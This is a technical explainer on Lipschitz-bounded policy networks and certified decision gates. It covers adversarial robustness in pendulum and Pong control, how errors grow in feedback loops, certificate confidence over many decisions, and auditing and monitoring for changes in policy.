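When the action is a number, such as a motor's torque, an input error of ε changes it by at most Lε. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested whether this limit makes whole runs more robust. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. An ordinary network learned to switch abruptly between full torque in opposite directions. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 4 changed its torque more gradually and did almost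 as well, with a reward of −157 against −153, where zero is best. The bounded network could still hold the pendulum upright with a delay of 0.1 seconds or an attack of size 0.11 on its readings, but the ordinary one could not. Lowering the bound to 3 harmed performance.

The researchers also trained networks to play the video game Pong from its images, where the best possible score is 21. They then looked for the smallest attack, in Euclidean distance, that made each network lose on average:

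| Network | Proven constant | Score without attack | Smallest attack that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | −19.4 | not tested, already losing |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

Sandwich layers limit the constant of the whole network while letting individual weight matrices have norms above 1, so they can represent more functions than orthogonal layers with the same bound. With a constant of 10, the Sandwich network scored almost as well as the ordinary network and withstood attacks more than ten times as large. Spectral normalization failed at 10 because its bound is loose. The steepest slope the researchers found in the spectrally normalized networks was 2.8, so they were much flatter than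 the limit of 10 required.

To give a Sandwich network a Lipschitz constant of γ, Barbara and colleagues take a network with constant 1 and multiply both its input and its output by √γ. As with the gate's factor f, the bound is valid for any γ, but training gives good results only in a middle range.

The results for whole games were measured, and the bound does not certify them. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, an attack of size 200 could in principle move the outputs by 2,000, so the bound guarantees nothing about who wins.

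### Errors that feed the next input

Each action affects the next state, so a small error can grow even if every action is certified. Suppose two runs start 0.01 apart and each step multiplies the gap by at most 1.2. After ten steps, the gap can be as large as 0.01 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 0.06. If the runs start with no gap but each step adds a new error of up to 0.01, the gap can reach about 0.26 after ten steps. With a factor of 0.8, the initial gap shrinks to at most about 0.001 after ten steps, and the repeated errors never add up to more than 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

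A designer can bound this factor using Lipschitz constants. If the next state changes by at most 0.9 times the change in the current state plus 0.3 times the change in the action, a control policy with Lipschitz constant L gives a factor of at most 0.9 + 0.3L. For L = 1, this bound is 1.2.

This bound can be far too pessimistic because it ignores the direction of the control policy's response. If the next state is 0.9x + 0.3u and the policy is u = −x, the next state is 0.6x, so errors shrink at every step even though the bound allows them to grow. Lowering L to zero would improve the bound to 0.9 but make the real system worse, because the policy would no longer correct errors. *ContractionPPO* (2026) therefore analyzes the robot and its control policy as one system, and uses the Lipschitz constants of its networks to bound how quickly nearby runs approach each other.

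A one-step proof can also cover any number of steps if it shows that the state never leaves a safe set. In the example, suppose the control policy's reading of x can be wrong by 0.01, which moves the next state by up to 0.003. If x is within 0.01 of zero, the next state is within 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.009, so it stays in that range. The same argument applies to every later step. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) applies this approach to heating control, where the safe set contains the states in which all eight zones of a building are within their temperature limits.

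Without feedback, nothing corrects an error along the way. Huang and colleagues, who certify fixed sequences of robot controls, prove that a difference the data can't rule out at one step is multiplied through all the later steps, so every sound tube has to be wide enough to contain the result. Their method still certified 98% of the safe plans for a simulated car when the plans followed a corridor with 400 observations, up from 49% with 25.

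The observations need to be close to the plans being checked. When a learned control policy generated the plans, the method refused 5% of those in the quarter closest to the observations and 96% of those in the quarter farthest away. Placing the same number of observations where the policy's plans went raised the share of safe plans certified from 70% to 97%.

Held-out tests have a similar weakness. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure an imitating controller's error on an expert's runs, but the deployed controller encounters states that result from its own actions. If a gate's decisions influence later records, its evaluation set should therefore come from runs in which that gate made the decisions.

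### Confidence over a million decisions

If each certificate has some chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false grows with the number of decisions, even when the decisions don't affect each other. Lipschitz certificates avoid this problem because the proof covers every input at once, so a million of them are as certain as one, provided that the constant is valid. A randomized-smoothing certificate relies on a sample of noisy copies of the input, and under the usual settings of Delattre and colleagues it can be false with a probability of up to 0.1%. Over 1,000 decisions with independent samples, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.

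To keep that chance below 1% over the gate's lifetime, a designer can divide the 1% evenly among the planned decisions. The stricter requirement for each decision lowers the robust-safe allow rate, as Delattre and colleagues found on their finance policies:

| Test | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 0.1% error per decision | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
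| Smoothing, 1% divided evenly | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Lipschitz | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The 12% in the top row comes with no useful lifetime guarantee. (The 64% is one of the higher results for Lipschitz gates, which vary widely between runs.)

The decline occurs because the voting requirement gets stricter as the planned number of decisions grows. With the standard 2,000 copies and eight label combinations, a record can pass with up to three dissenting votes per combination if the gate is configured for 1,000 decisions. For a million decisions, the vote on every combination must be unanimous. Beyond about 8.5 million, even unanimous votes would not be enough.

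A designer who doesn't know how many decisions the gate will make can give decision number t a share proportional to 1/t², because these shares have a finite sum. Early decisions get larger shares, and the allow rate fell from 21% at the start to almost nothing. Under the same settings, no record could pass after roughly 2,300 decisions. Drawing more copies when needed, up to 8,000, restored the rate to between 22% and 29% but required 4 to 16 times as much sampling.

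A Lipschitz gate still accumulates mistakes that its proof doesn't cover. If 3% of records have errors beyond the budget, 1,000 records will contain about 30 of them. If 1% of allows are false because the gate misplaces the limit, 1,000 allows will include about 10 false ones. The 95% confidence from the evaluation set applies to a single statement about one network, so it doesn't have to be divided among decisions. But that statement limits the rate of false allows, so their number can keep growing as the gate makes more decisions.

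### When the policy changes but the gate doesn't

The evaluation result also depends on the policy staying the same. Suppose a company lowers its limit from 0.60 to 0.55 but keeps the gate 0.60 − x. At ε = 0.10, the gate still allows ratings below 0.50, although only those up to 0.45 are now robust-safe. If ratings are spread evenly, the false-allow rate rises from zero to 10%, and nothing in the gate's output shows the change.

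If the company knows about the change in advance, it can raise the required score until it has trained and tested a new gate. Suppose the new policy brings unsafe records closer by at most δ, and the gate never overestimated the distance under the old policy. Raising the required score from Lε to L(ε + δ) then keeps the gate sound. In the example, δ is 0.05, so the required score rises from 0.10 to 0.15, which is the same as multiplying the constant by κ = 1.5.

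Excess margin can hide the effect of a change in policy. Delattre and colleagues tested gates on a policy whose threshold they had kept out of training. Under attack, the false-allow rate of an uncertified gate rose from 1.7% to 47.5%, while the certified gate made no false allows. They don't explain the certified gate's result, but a gate that already refuses many safe records near the limit can still avoid false allows when the limit shifts slightly, unlike a gate that fits the old limit exactly.

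Traffic can also change. When the researchers simulated an attacker who chose inputs close to the limit, the exact test still made no false allows, but its refusals rose from 41% to 99%. A company could then have far more cases to review, even though its gate was sound.

Unannounced changes have to be found by auditing. An auditor samples allowed decisions and checks each one against the current policy over the whole fault budget. Looking for actual losses isn't enough, because a false allow causes no harm when the record happens to be correct. Audit results may also arrive late. If a gate allows 200 payments a day and each audit takes a week, the gate will have allowed another 1,400 payments by the time an audit started right after a change is complete.

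Delattre and colleagues tested a monitor that compares two windows of audited decisions and raises an alarm when the false-allow rate changes by more than a threshold. They varied the delay from an hour to a week, the window from 500 to 5,000 decisions, and the threshold between 2 and 5 percentage points. In 15 of 18 settings, the monitor always detected a large shift in the correct labels and raised no false alarms. It caught a subtly over-permissive gate only 33–67% of the time, and only with the lower threshold. With that threshold and small windows, it also raised false alarms in about 17% of runs with no change. This is unsurprising, because at a false-allow rate of 30%, the rates in two windows of 500 decisions typically differ by about 3 points by chance alone.

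A 95% upper limit on the false-allow rate is valid for one planned check. An auditor who recalculates it every week and stops at a favorable result has many chances to be wrong. To keep the limit valid under repeated checking, the auditor can divide the permitted 5% error among all the checks, for example in proportion to 1/k² for check number k. If the auditor checks after every 100 audits and finds no false allows, the limit is 3.4% after 100 audits, 1.3% after 500 and 0.8% after 1,000, compared with 0.3% for a single planned check after 1,000.

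Delattre and colleagues report such a limit for their card-transaction data, with a false-allow rate of at most 2.1% established after about 500 to 1,000 audits. But the same table lists a baseline rate of 28–34% for audited decisions on what they describe as the same stream. The two figures can't both be right for the same gate and the same definition of a false allow. In 1,000 audits, a rate of 28% would produce about 280 false allows, while a limit of 2.1% requires fewer than 20. The preprint attributes the higher figure to a weak signal, so that figure may come from a gate trained on fraud labels, but the preprint doesn't reconcile the two. The 2.1% limit is therefore poor evidence of how often deployed gates make false allows.

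A cumulative limit also responds slowly to change because old results keep the average low. After 10,000 audits with 2% false allows, another 1,000 with 12% raise the overall rate only to 2.9%. When the researchers simulated a jump from 2% to 12%, their cumulative rule stopped the gate only after another 9,881 audits, which would include nearly 1,200 false allows. They therefore use the cumulative limit for the gate's lifetime record and the two-window monitor to detect recent changes.
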